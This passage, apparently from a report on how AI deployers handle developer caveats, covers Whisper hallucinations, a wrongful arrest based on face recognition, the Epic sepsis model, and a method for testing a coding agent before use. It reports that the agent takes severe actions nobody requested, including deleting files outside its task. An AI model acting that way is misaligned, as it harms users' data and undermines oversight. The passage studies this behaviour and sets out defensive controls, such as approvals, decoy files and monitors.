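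The 1.4% rate is per segment, and segments average 10 seconds, so a ten-minute recording contains about 60 of them. If the errors were independent, 57% of such recordings would contain at least one. Longer recordings would be more likely to contain an error, which may partly explain the invented text that a University of Michigan researcher told the Associated Press he had found in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings.

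The study is a limited guide to medical use because the recordings were interviews in which people retold Cinderella or described pictures, not consultations. The method missed any invented text that came out the same both times, so the true rate was probably higher. But Whisper later improved. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, and a random sample of 250 segments yielded one new case.

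They found no comparable inventions when they ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. This comparison favours the competitors, because the researchers had selected the segments for Whisper's failures. A fair test would also include segments on which the other services were likely to fail. (Schellmann was an author of both this study and the Associated Press investigation, so the two are not independent.)

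Researchers still treat the fault as unsolved. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. The test is deliberately hard, since the only correct output is no text at all. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that developers have trained other transcription models on Whisper's output, so its defects may spread to products that don't carry its name.

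### Nabla's defence

Nabla did not dispute that Whisper invents text, and said this was why it had spent three years and $5 million training its own version on 7,000 hours of medical audio. Before anything enters the patient's record, a language model drafts a note from the transcript, the system splits the note into single facts, and another query checks each fact against the transcript and what is known about the patient.

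This check should catch many errors by the model that writes the note, but it is much less useful against the fault OpenAI warned about. If the transcription model invents a symptom, the symptom will be in the transcript, so the check will find support for it.

Nabla also tested its model on the study's 187 segments. Raison and Humeau, in *Assessing the reliability of Nabla’s speech-to-text engine*, reported that three rounds of human review found no invented text. This is only modest evidence in Nabla's favour, because the segments were ones on which a different model had failed, and by December 2023 OpenAI's own Whisper passed 175 of them. Even on similar recordings, zero errors in 187 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.6%.

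Finally, Nabla said that it monitors the edits doctors make and that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue. This is weak evidence that hallucinations are rare, because doctors won't edit or report the ones they don't notice.

### What later studies of medical transcription found

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) gives a more independent view through a randomised trial. The trial assigned 238 doctors to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of writing notes. It began in November 2024, nine days after the Associated Press story. Doctors with Nabla used it for about 7,000 visits, and their note-writing time fell by 9.5% relative to the control group. On a five-point scale, they reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and doctors with DAX gave almost the same answer. The trial recorded one mild adverse event.

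That is reassuring about serious harm over two months, though a trial of this size could easily miss a rare injury. It is less reassuring about accuracy, because the doctors could report only the errors they noticed, and these weren't limited to invented text.

Buyers can also make accuracy a low priority. In Ontario, the provincial procurement agency approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, as these tools are known, after giving each the same two simulated consultations to write up. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports what the agency's medical evaluators found in the notes:

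| Error in the notes | Approved vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information, such as a blood test nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one of the two tests | 17 |

The evaluators therefore had written evidence of the faults before the agency approved the products. But accuracy counted for 4% of the score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. There was no minimum mark, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval.

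These tools do not necessarily use Whisper, and a language model can invent a blood test even from a perfect transcript. Two recordings are also too few for a reliable error rate. If anything, the test favored the vendors, because they produced the notes offline and could have run each recording several times.

After the audit, Ontario's minister responsible for procurement offered the same defence as Nabla, telling journalists that humans are still part of the equation (CP24, 2026). Guidelines instructed doctors to review the notes, but the software did not prompt them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended making this confirmation compulsory.

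How well doctors catch these errors in ordinary practice is still uncertain. An evaluation in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* found that AI scribes' notes were consistently worse than human clinicians', particularly in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, accept that the tools save time and often produce reasonable notes, but argue that hospitals adopted them well before there was robust evidence, and that nobody yet knows whether they are safe.

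### Face recognition and the arrest of Robert Williams

A face recognition search compares a photograph with a database and returns the faces that look most like it. The usual caveat is that a match is a lead for investigators and does not by itself justify an arrest. Detroit police wrote in a 2019 policy, quoted by the ACLU of Maryland, that a result "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION".

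Some vendors add a technical caveat about the score, which rates how similar two faces are. The operator chooses the score above which a candidate counts as a match. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's Rekognition at the default setting of 80%, and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon responded that it recommended 99% for police work. A police force that kept the default would have been using a lower setting than Amazon recommended, perhaps without knowing it.

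A high threshold reduces false matches, but a match still isn't proof. Many police systems apply no threshold and return a ranked list of candidates, so if the culprit isn't in the database, an innocent person is still at the top.

After a thief stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, the Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through their facial recognition software, which flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photo. The state police sent the result to Detroit police in a report. According to Kashmir Hill's 2020 account in *The New York Times*, the report carried a notice in bold capitals at the top that the result was not a positive identification and not probable cause for arrest.

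Detroit detectives then put Williams's photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. She picked him out. In January 2020, officers arrested him outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

The lineup added very little evidence to the software's match. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and a witness who knew the thief only from the same video was likely to pick him for the same reason. A detective could still believe that the lineup was the corroboration the caveat called for.

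The caveat also had to pass from the detective to the magistrate who approved the arrest. Williams's lawyers alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* page. They also said that Detroit had no policy on the technology when police ran the search and had failed to train its officers in the technology's dangers.

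Metro Times reported that police arrested two other Detroiters after faulty matches even under the city's new written policy. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), ACLU lawyer Phil Mayor said police had treated the technology as a magic bullet when they should have treated it as a lead to corroborate.

### How common the practice is, and how police defend it

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), the broadest review of police practice, identified 75 US police departments that use face recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases that led to arrests. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* reports that 17 of the 40 gave too little detail to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the remaining 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Fortune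 (2025) adds that police in most of these cases failed to gather basic information such as alibis, and that they ignored contradictory evidence, including DNA.

Fifteen out of 23 is a high proportion, but it includes departments that did this only once, so it doesn't show what share of arrests lacked other evidence. The departments that released usable records may also differ from the rest, although it's hard to say whether they are better or worse.

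According to Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025), the Post's reporters knew of eight wrongful arrests and thought these were probably a small sample, since most departments don't have to disclose that they used the technology. Without that disclosure, defendants may not know there was a search to challenge.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports that the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change how its police use facial recognition. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the main terms. Police may not arrest someone solely on a match, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. They need independent and reliable evidence connecting the person to the crime before they hold a lineup. Officers must have training on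 the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.

These terms close the loophole in the original caveat by specifying which evidence doesn't count. The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also requires both the examiner who runs a search and the investigator who receives the result to complete their parts of a standard form. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

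Detroit's police chief, James White, defended the department by calling the new policy a national best practice. Biometric Update defended the technology more generally, blaming lax police work and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence. That seems partly right, since an officer who had checked Williams's whereabouts could have cleared him. But a vendor can predict that some customers will be careless, and a search tool that returns a named person with a high score makes it easy for officers to stop investigating.

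The settlement binds only Detroit, and wrongful arrests have continued elsewhere. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists later cases, including those of Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, and Beau Burgess, whom police arrested in Orlando, Florida, a month later.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health record systems to hospitals. It also offers a model that uses patients' records to alert staff to those who may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by 2021.

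Epic's documents reported the model's accuracy as an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. A hospital elsewhere therefore needed to know whether the result would hold for its own patients, and at what point in the illness Epic had measured it.

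Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) describes how Stanford researchers compared the documents for 12 clinical models that Epic supplies to hospitals with 15 sets of expert guidelines. About 90% of the models largely met the dozen most common recommendations, such as stating the tool's purpose and training data, but across all 220 recommendations the rate was barely 40%. Only a third of the models had been tested in a setting other than the one that supplied their training data. Few of the documents covered whether accuracy changed over time, and almost none compared the benefit of early warnings with the harm of false alarms.

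No vendor could reasonably be expected to meet 220 recommendations from 15 groups of experts, so the 40% figure sounds worse than it is. Which recommendations Epic met is more informative. It documented how it built the models but left out much of what a hospital would need to decide whether to rely on them.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports how University of Michigan researchers checked the sepsis model against records from their own hospital, which used it. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert setting, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient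 who had sepsis.

Doctors were already treating many of the patients with sepsis the model found. An early warning is meant to help patients who have not received antibiotics promptly, and the model flagged 183 of these, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Timing probably explains much of the gap between the two accuracy figures. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. By then, doctors have often started tests and treatment, and the model's score can reflect their orders. Both figures can therefore be correct, but 0.80 measures how well the model detects sepsis around the time doctors do. A buyer who took it as a measure of early warning would have greatly overestimated how well the model provides it.

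Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had not allowed for the analysis and tuning a hospital must do before using the model. The Michigan study covers one hospital system, and a better alert setting might have helped there. But changing the setting only trades missed cases for false alarms and does not change the AUC. If hospitals did need to adapt the model first, Epic should have stated that next to the accuracy figure.

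In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic now recommended that each hospital train it on its own patients' data before using it. The company also changed the definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics. The training recommendation makes the missing condition a step of the installation. The next section covers how a deployer can run such a test, and a later one covers the rules on documenting clinical software.

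### Which caveats were lost and which were overridden

The Detroit detectives had the caveat in front of them, in capitals, on the same document as the match, so longer documentation or a better link would not have helped Williams. But the warning ruled out arrest on a match alone without saying what further evidence was needed, and an officer under pressure to close a case could treat a lineup as enough. The settlement helps because it sets specific requirements that a court can enforce.

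Much of the information hospitals needed about Epic's model stayed with the vendor, or perhaps nobody had worked it out. Doctors at Michigan had not seen the caveat, so they couldn't have overridden it. Better documentation might well have helped, since a hospital that knew the accuracy figure depended on timing would have had a clear reason to test the model first.

OpenAI's caveat about Whisper failed in different ways at Microsoft and Nabla. Microsoft weakened it in one catalogue entry and dropped it from another. Nabla knew the caveat well and judged that its own engineering had dealt with the problem. An integrator can legitimately make that judgment, because OpenAI's advice was about the model it released and Nabla had changed that model. But the hospitals had to take Nabla's word for it. Nabla's published test covered 187 short clips, none of them from a consultation, and without the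 audio nobody could check the notes afterwards.

In both medical transcription cases, the last safeguard was a doctor reading the note. That is a lot to expect of someone who uses the tool to save time. The police cases suggest this safeguard may fail, because they also relied on a person to check the machine's suggestion, and the person often didn't.

### Caveats that worked leave no story

All of these cases came to light because something went wrong. A hospital that read Whisper's model card and decided against using the model for medical notes would not have appeared in the Associated Press investigation, and a detective who checked an alibi and dropped the lead would not have made the news. So the cases are good evidence of how caveats fail, but not of how often.

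Many failures also go unnoticed, which biases the sample the other way. An invented symptom can stay in a patient's record for years after the vendor has deleted the audio. A person wrongly arrested after a face recognition search may plead guilty to a lesser charge without learning of the search.

To estimate a rate, researchers need to look at every case, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong. The Michigan team did this for sepsis by counting all hospital stays during which the model was running. The Detroit settlement similarly requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. But that audit will miss the investigations in which the caveat worked best, because a detective who dropped a weak lead never applied for a warrant.

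## Receiving a caveat: what a deployer does with it

University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's records and found that it gave little early warning, but the hospital was already using it. A deployer can do most of this testing before a system goes live. The seven-step procedure below ends with an entry in a caveat register. It combines published methods with ordinary risk management, and the sequence as a whole is untested.

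| Step | Usual failure | Sign that it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the documents | The deployer has only the vendor's product pages | Nobody can name the model version or produce its card |
| 2. Extract every caveat | The reader stops after the opening summary | All the caveats come from the first few pages |
| 3. Discard those that cannot apply | Someone marks a caveat "not relevant" to save work | Discarded caveats have no reason beside them, or all have the same one |
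| 4. Turn the rest into questions | The questions are about the model in general | A stranger to the firm could answer them |
| 5. Test locally | The test has too few tasks, or only easy ones | The test found no problems, and nobody knows how common a problem it could have missed |
| 6. Accept, control or refuse | The launch settles the matter | The decision is dated after the launch |
| 7. Record an owner and a review date | The owner is a department | Review dates have passed and nothing has changed |

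### Getting the documents and extracting the caveats

A deployer needs the developer's original documents as well as the vendor's, since the vendor may have weakened or dropped a caveat, as Microsoft did with Whisper's. The deployer may first have to find out who the developer is. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) proposes a simple inventory of who supplies the data, models, programs and infrastructure behind each AI system. It is designed to show people without much AI expertise whom to ask for details. For a tool that summarises meetings, the inventory would cover the underlying model, any fine-tuning, the documents the tool retrieves, the system prompt and the app itself.

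The inventory also has to keep up with software updates. Sheh and Geappen give the example of an update that adds an AI keyboard to a tablet running medical records software. Staff may not realise at first that AI is now influencing what they enter.

If the vendor won't name the model, the deployer can press for an answer before signing, test the product without knowing what is inside it, or buy something else. If the deployer does get the documents, it should save dated copies, because developers edit the originals after release.

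For the second step, a person can read the whole card, or an AI model can draft a list of caveats. Because models often alter hedges and conditions, the AI should copy each caveat word for word with its page number, and a person should check the list against the chapters most relevant to the intended use. The list should also include conditions on test results.

A good reason to discard a caveat is a fact about the deployment. For example, a firm that uses GPT-5.6 Sol only for programming can set aside the results on mental health conversations because it has no public chatbot. That fact could change, so the firm should keep the caveat and the reason for discarding it on file. Deciding that a problem is unlikely to occur in the deployment is a judgement about risk, which belongs in the sixth step.

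### Turning a caveat into a question

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that how a model is used determines which of its risks matter. A low rate of false summaries may be fine for film reviews but dangerous for legal contracts. The IBM researchers took five risks from the company's catalogue and asked a panel of five specialists when each would be relevant. The panel came up with 14 conditions, which the researchers turned into questions.

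One condition was that a malicious user who can prompt a model may be able to manipulate its output. The project owner of a chatbot in a tourist attraction's visitor centre would answer questions such as whether the model's input includes anything written by people. Visitors type their own questions, so this risk would go forward for review.

Piorkowski and colleagues divided the questions among three questionnaires for different stages. The project owner, who may know little about AI, describes the problem and the people affected. Once the firm has chosen a model, a data scientist reads its documentation, and someone later checks that the final use complies with the model's terms. "Not found in the documentation" is a valid answer, but Piorkowski and colleagues would then treat the risk as still open, though they leave the final decision to the organisation.

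The paper presents a design with a worked example but reports no trial with real deployers. Still, the method suits caveats well. For example, a deployer can turn "Supervise the agent's work" into "Who is watching when the agent runs overnight, and could they stop a deletion in time?" If the firm can't answer that question, it has found a gap before running any test.

### Why the developer's result may not hold

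Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

Here *M* is the model, *S* is the scaffolding (the prompt, memory, tools and other software around the model) and *C* is the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. A test of *M* alone can't establish *B* unless *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference.

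They illustrate this with two medical tools built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The tools behave differently, although a test of the model alone would give both the same score.

The same prompt can also affect models differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues collected 180 transcripts from three models under four kinds of scaffolding. A prompt telling the model to help users check its answers raised one model to the top score for doing so but had no measurable effect on another. A deployer that relies on such a prompt as a control therefore needs to retest it when switching models. None of the 16 benchmarks they examined measured whether a model helps users check its output, so a deployer can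 learn little from a developer's scores about whether human review will work.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest study of scaffolding, found more mixed results. Gringras ran 60,112 scored tests on six models, both directly and inside three kinds of agent software. Two of the three changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts for several helpers and then combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. The effect varied widely between models. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, the third kind lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

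Part of that drop probably came from the test rather than the models. When the software split up multiple-choice questions, the helpers usually didn't receive the answer options. Gringras found that removing the options can by itself change a score by 5 to 20 points. The developer's score is still no more useful to a deployer, whose users seldom ask multiple-choice questions. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

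Permissions mainly affect how much harm an error can do. An agent with read-only access may try to delete a database just as often as one with full access, but the attempt will fail. OpenAI did not state the permission settings behind its figures for Sol, so a deployer can't tell whether its own settings are looser.

A deployer's data and users also differ from the developer's. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecasts of ChatGPT's misbehaviour with the rates OpenAI later observed. Forecasts based on the company's own recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were less accurate but still informative, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 and many forecasts within a factor of about 3.

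Safeguards can interfere with each other. Neumann and Singh use the term "cascade" for the way components in a supply chain amplify, dampen or cancel each other's effects. They imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another, from a different supplier, classifies the situation as a crisis, and the model responds accordingly. A passing remark ends up as a formal report, even though each component may have worked as its maker intended.

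Neumann and Singh offer an argument but no experiments, so they can't show how common such cascades are. They do explain why testing only the finished product may reveal the false alarm but not which component caused it. A deployer can narrow down the cause by changing one component at a time, if the vendor allows it.

### Choosing a local test

*Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, found that even they did not use published ones to evaluate deployed systems.

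A deployer can test the agent by replaying past tasks on copies of its data, which is safe and fairly realistic. A limited pilot also shows how staff behave, such as whether they approve every request without reading it, but mistakes in a pilot can do real damage. The deployer can also plant a trap, such as a decoy file that the agent has no reason to touch. This can show whether a control works, but not how often it would be needed.

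Whichever it chooses, the deployer should use the prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards it plans to use in production. It should pick tasks at random from its real workload and decide in advance what counts as a failure. Running 2,000 different tasks once each is much more informative than running 50 tasks 40 times each.

### How many incidents to expect

Suppose a firm plans to run 1,000 agent tasks a day with Sol. At the rate of about 0.25% that Transformer took from OpenAI's chart, the firm should expect

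1,000 × 0.0025 = 2.5 incidents a day

If incidents are independent, about one day in twelve would have none and one day in nine would have five or more.

But that rate is per turn, not per task. If a typical task has four turns and each carries the same risk, about 1% of tasks would include an incident, or ten a day. The rest of this example assumes one turn per task.

The rate may also differ outside OpenAI, which warned of this but didn't say by how much. As a rough guide, its research found that ChatGPT forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and occasionally by a factor of about ten. If the firm allows for a factor of ten in either direction, it could see anything from one incident every four days to 25 a day, which is too wide a range for planning.

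The firm therefore replays 2,000 past tasks on copies of its data and finds eight severe incidents, a rate of 0.4%. The table shows what the firm could conclude from tests of different sizes with the same observed rate.

| Tasks tested | Incidents found | 95% range for the true rate | Incidents a day at 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.05% to 1.4% | 0.5 to 14 |
| **2,000** | **8** | **0.17% to 0.79%** | **1.7 to 7.9** |
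| 10,000 | 40 | 0.29% to 0.54% | 2.9 to 5.4 |

By testing 2,000 tasks, the firm can plan for roughly two to eight incidents a day. Testing 10,000 would narrow the range further but probably wouldn't change the decision, because even two incidents a day justify controls.

Checking the results may take longer than running the test. At three minutes each, a person would need 100 hours to review 2,000 records. An automated monitor could pick out suspicious records, but somebody should also read a random sample of the rest to see what the monitor misses.

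A small test that finds nothing can be falsely reassuring. If the true rate is 0.25%, a test of 300 tasks has a 47% chance of finding no incidents. When a test finds none, dividing three by the number of tasks gives a rough upper limit on the true rate. Zero incidents in 300 tasks is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, or ten incidents a day for this firm.

Some harms are too rare to measure this way. OpenAI's chart puts destructive actions at about 0.019% of tasks, which would be about one every five working days at this firm. A test of 2,000 tasks would find none about two times in three, and the firm would need nearly 16,000 tasks without an incident to rule out that rate. It makes more sense to assume that the agent will try to delete files and test whether the control stops it. The firm can put decoy files outside the project folder, order the agent to delete them,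 and check that the deletion fails.

### Deciding, and writing the entry

Accepting a risk means going ahead without further protection, so the person who signs should have the authority to bear the loss. Averages can mislead because they don't show how much incidents differ in severity. If each incident takes half an hour to fix, two to eight a day would take the firm one to four hours of work, which it might accept. Losing a customer database could be unacceptable even if it rarely happened.

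Controlling a risk means adding a limit or a check, and the next section covers the technical options. A deployer can also refuse only part of a deployment. The firm in this example can let Sol edit code but keep it away from tasks that require access to live data.

The register entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Caveat | Sol goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5. "It is important for users to supervise the agent's work", particularly on long tasks. |
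| Source | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 System Card, section 7.2. Copy saved 7 September 2026. |
| Why it applies | Sol will run 1,000 coding tasks a day, some overnight with nobody watching. |
| Question | How often does Sol take a severe action nobody requested, with the firm's prompt, tools and permissions? |
| Developer's evidence | About 0.25% of turns for the commonest type, among OpenAI's own staff. Permission settings not found in the documentation. |
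| Local evidence | 8 incidents in 2,000 replayed tasks. Expect 2 to 8 a day without controls. |
| Still unknown | How often Sol deletes important data. The test was too small. |
| Decision | **Control** for code. **Refuse** for any task that needs write access to live databases. |
| Controls | A person approves each deletion outside the project folder. The agent has no live credentials and cannot alter backups. Decoy test passed 16 September. |
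| Owner | Head of developer tools, by name. Deputy: security lead, by name. |
| Review | 14 December 2026. Earlier if the model, prompt, tools or permissions change, or after any confirmed loss of data. |

The "still unknown" line stops a later reader from taking the local test as proof that Sol doesn't delete data. The developer's figure and the firm's own are on separate evidence lines because they may go out of date at different times.

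When the firm uses Sol in a second product, it can reuse the caveat and its source, but it has to rework the question and the local evidence. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that a model's risks remain known when its use changes, which saves effort.

### Small deployers and unwilling vendors

Few small organisations could do all this. A dental practice has nobody to read an 80-page system card, and the vendor of its booking assistant may refuse to say which model it uses. Large organisations struggle too. k4i's *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong* summarises an April 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office on five federal bodies, including the Department of Defense. All five had trouble getting access to experts when buying AI. The Open Contracting Partnership (2025) cites an assessment in which US states did worst at building AI expertise.

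Low task volume is another problem. A firm that runs 20 tasks a day would need 100 working days to reach 2,000. At OpenAI's rate, it would see only about one incident a month, but that incident could still be serious. The firm is probably better off skipping the measurement and instead starting with tight permissions, then loosening them only where the work requires it.

Buyers can share some of the work. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page, the city's staff found vendors hesitant to give information about privacy and data use, and other public bodies had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form the GovAI Coalition. By August 2025 it had more than 850 member agencies, and members had submitted over 100 contracts for cooperative purchasing.

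The GovAI Coalition's main tool for getting essential technical details from vendors is the AI FactSheet, a form that vendors fill in about their product. Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains that a vendor can use one form for many customers, and that the coalition's standard contract terms require the vendor to keep it accurate. This gives a small town some of the bargaining power of a large buyer. For staffing, the coalition advises agencies to use existing employees, who can each fill several roles. Pitt Cyber's *Procuring Public Sector AI* offers first steps for local governments new to buying AI.

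Membership figures show that buyers want help, but they don't measure whether the form works. The main evidence on that is *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a qualitative study of the FactSheet. TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by one of the study's co-authors, gives an example of a vendor's answer, which says the chatbot "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests". That is little use to a buyer because it omits the accuracy figure and the test. The researchers scored answers from 1 to 3, reserving the top score for vendors that described specific tasks and named inappropriate or untested uses. They also found that the form serves three competing purposes, only one of which is judging quality. A standard form gets vendors to write something down, but someone at the agency still has to notice a vague answer and ask again.

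The US Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells federal agencies to request four things when they buy a language model: the acceptable use policy, the model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way to send feedback. Agencies can also ask a vendor that didn't develop the model what it has added, such as system prompts, fine-tuning or filters. A deployer needs this information to judge whether the developer's results still apply. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports one practitioner's view that the memo gives buyers "top cover" to ask harder questions.

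The memo's document list is broader than its purpose, which is truthfulness and political neutrality, and any extra requests should relate to those. By the memo's own account, what an agency can learn when it buys through a reseller depends on whether the developer will cooperate. A dental practice has even less assurance than a federal department of getting the documents.

Local tests are harder to share than documents. Twenty small firms could each contribute 100 tasks for a total of 2,000, but the result would apply to all of them only if they used similar prompts, tools and permissions. Pooling tests is most realistic for customers of the same product with the same default settings. Cities have some experience running their own tests. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) describes nearly 30 trials of new technology in San Antonio, including chatbots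 and AI cameras, each with a fixed end date. Royall called the findings "sobering". If cities published such results along with the configurations they tested, smaller cities could at least learn what to look for.

When a vendor refuses every request for information, the buyer can still follow the rule that a risk stays open until there is evidence to close it. The dental practice could write "model unknown, no test results supplied" in its register, let the assistant offer appointment times without access to patients' records, and have a receptionist confirm each booking.

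## Building a caveat into the product

A line in a register, such as "a person approves each deletion outside the project folder", protects nobody until someone builds it into the software or the daily routine. The same rule can take several forms. North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions by law, and *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes four ways healthcare administrators built the limit into their medical records software. Some prescribers saw an alert they could ignore, others saw one they had to close, and others saw one they had to answer before going on. In the fourth version, the software filled in a three-, five- or seven-day supply of opioids.

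An AI product offers a similar range of controls. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, using as an example the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol may delete files outside its task.

| Control | Applied to Sol | Caveats it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the point of use | A line beside the permission menu: "This model has deleted files outside the project" | The right response depends on the user's situation, and mistakes are easy to undo |
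| Confirmation step | Sol stops and asks before each deletion outside the project | The action is rare, and the user can judge it on the spot |
| Safe default | New sessions start in the sandbox, and the user can turn it off | The limit suits most users but gets in the way of a few |
| Permission | An administrator must grant access to other folders | The harm would fall on people other than the user |
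| Fixed limit | The agent's account has no rights over the backups | The harm is permanent, and there is hardly ever a good reason for the action |

### Notices and the alerts doctors override

A notice takes little work to build, so product teams add many of them, and users dismiss them without reading them. The best evidence comes from hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn about an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination with another drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts about drug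 combinations in 2020.

Many of those overrides were good decisions. A doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs for years, or may plan to monitor the patient closely. Depending on the study, reviewers judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that an alert can also have a delayed effect, because a doctor who overrides it may later arrange a heart test in response to the warning.

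*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found inappropriate overrides even in primary care practices that had already screened out the least important warnings. Doctors there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode most often, and judged about a third of them inappropriate. Some of those put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

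People often blame alert fatigue, in which too many irrelevant warnings teach the reader to dismiss them all. That is plausible, but researchers have seldom measured it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined it measurably. The paper recommends looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known starting point. A deployer who sees users dismissing 90% of notices can't tell from that figure alone whether the users are tired or the notices are wrong.

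Alerts can still do some good. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and 58 of them reported better prescribing, including all four that used only passive alerts. Only eight of the 13 randomised trials, the more rigorous design, found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies, and most of the 69 fell short on quality. Of the ten drug-combination alerts that the reviewers could assess separately, only five worked. These findings are compatible with high override rates, because an alert that changes one order in ten may be worthwhile if it takes the doctor two seconds.

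### Confirmation steps

Requiring people to respond to a warning may not make them more likely to heed it. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 1,963 clinicians. When they ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, one group got a standard passive alert and the other got an alert that demanded a response. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the passive alerts and 25% of the alerts that demanded a response. The margin of error is wide enough to hide a modest effect in either direction, but requiring a response clearly didn't have a large effect.

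Programmers treat confirmation prompts much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had answered 50 or more prompts.

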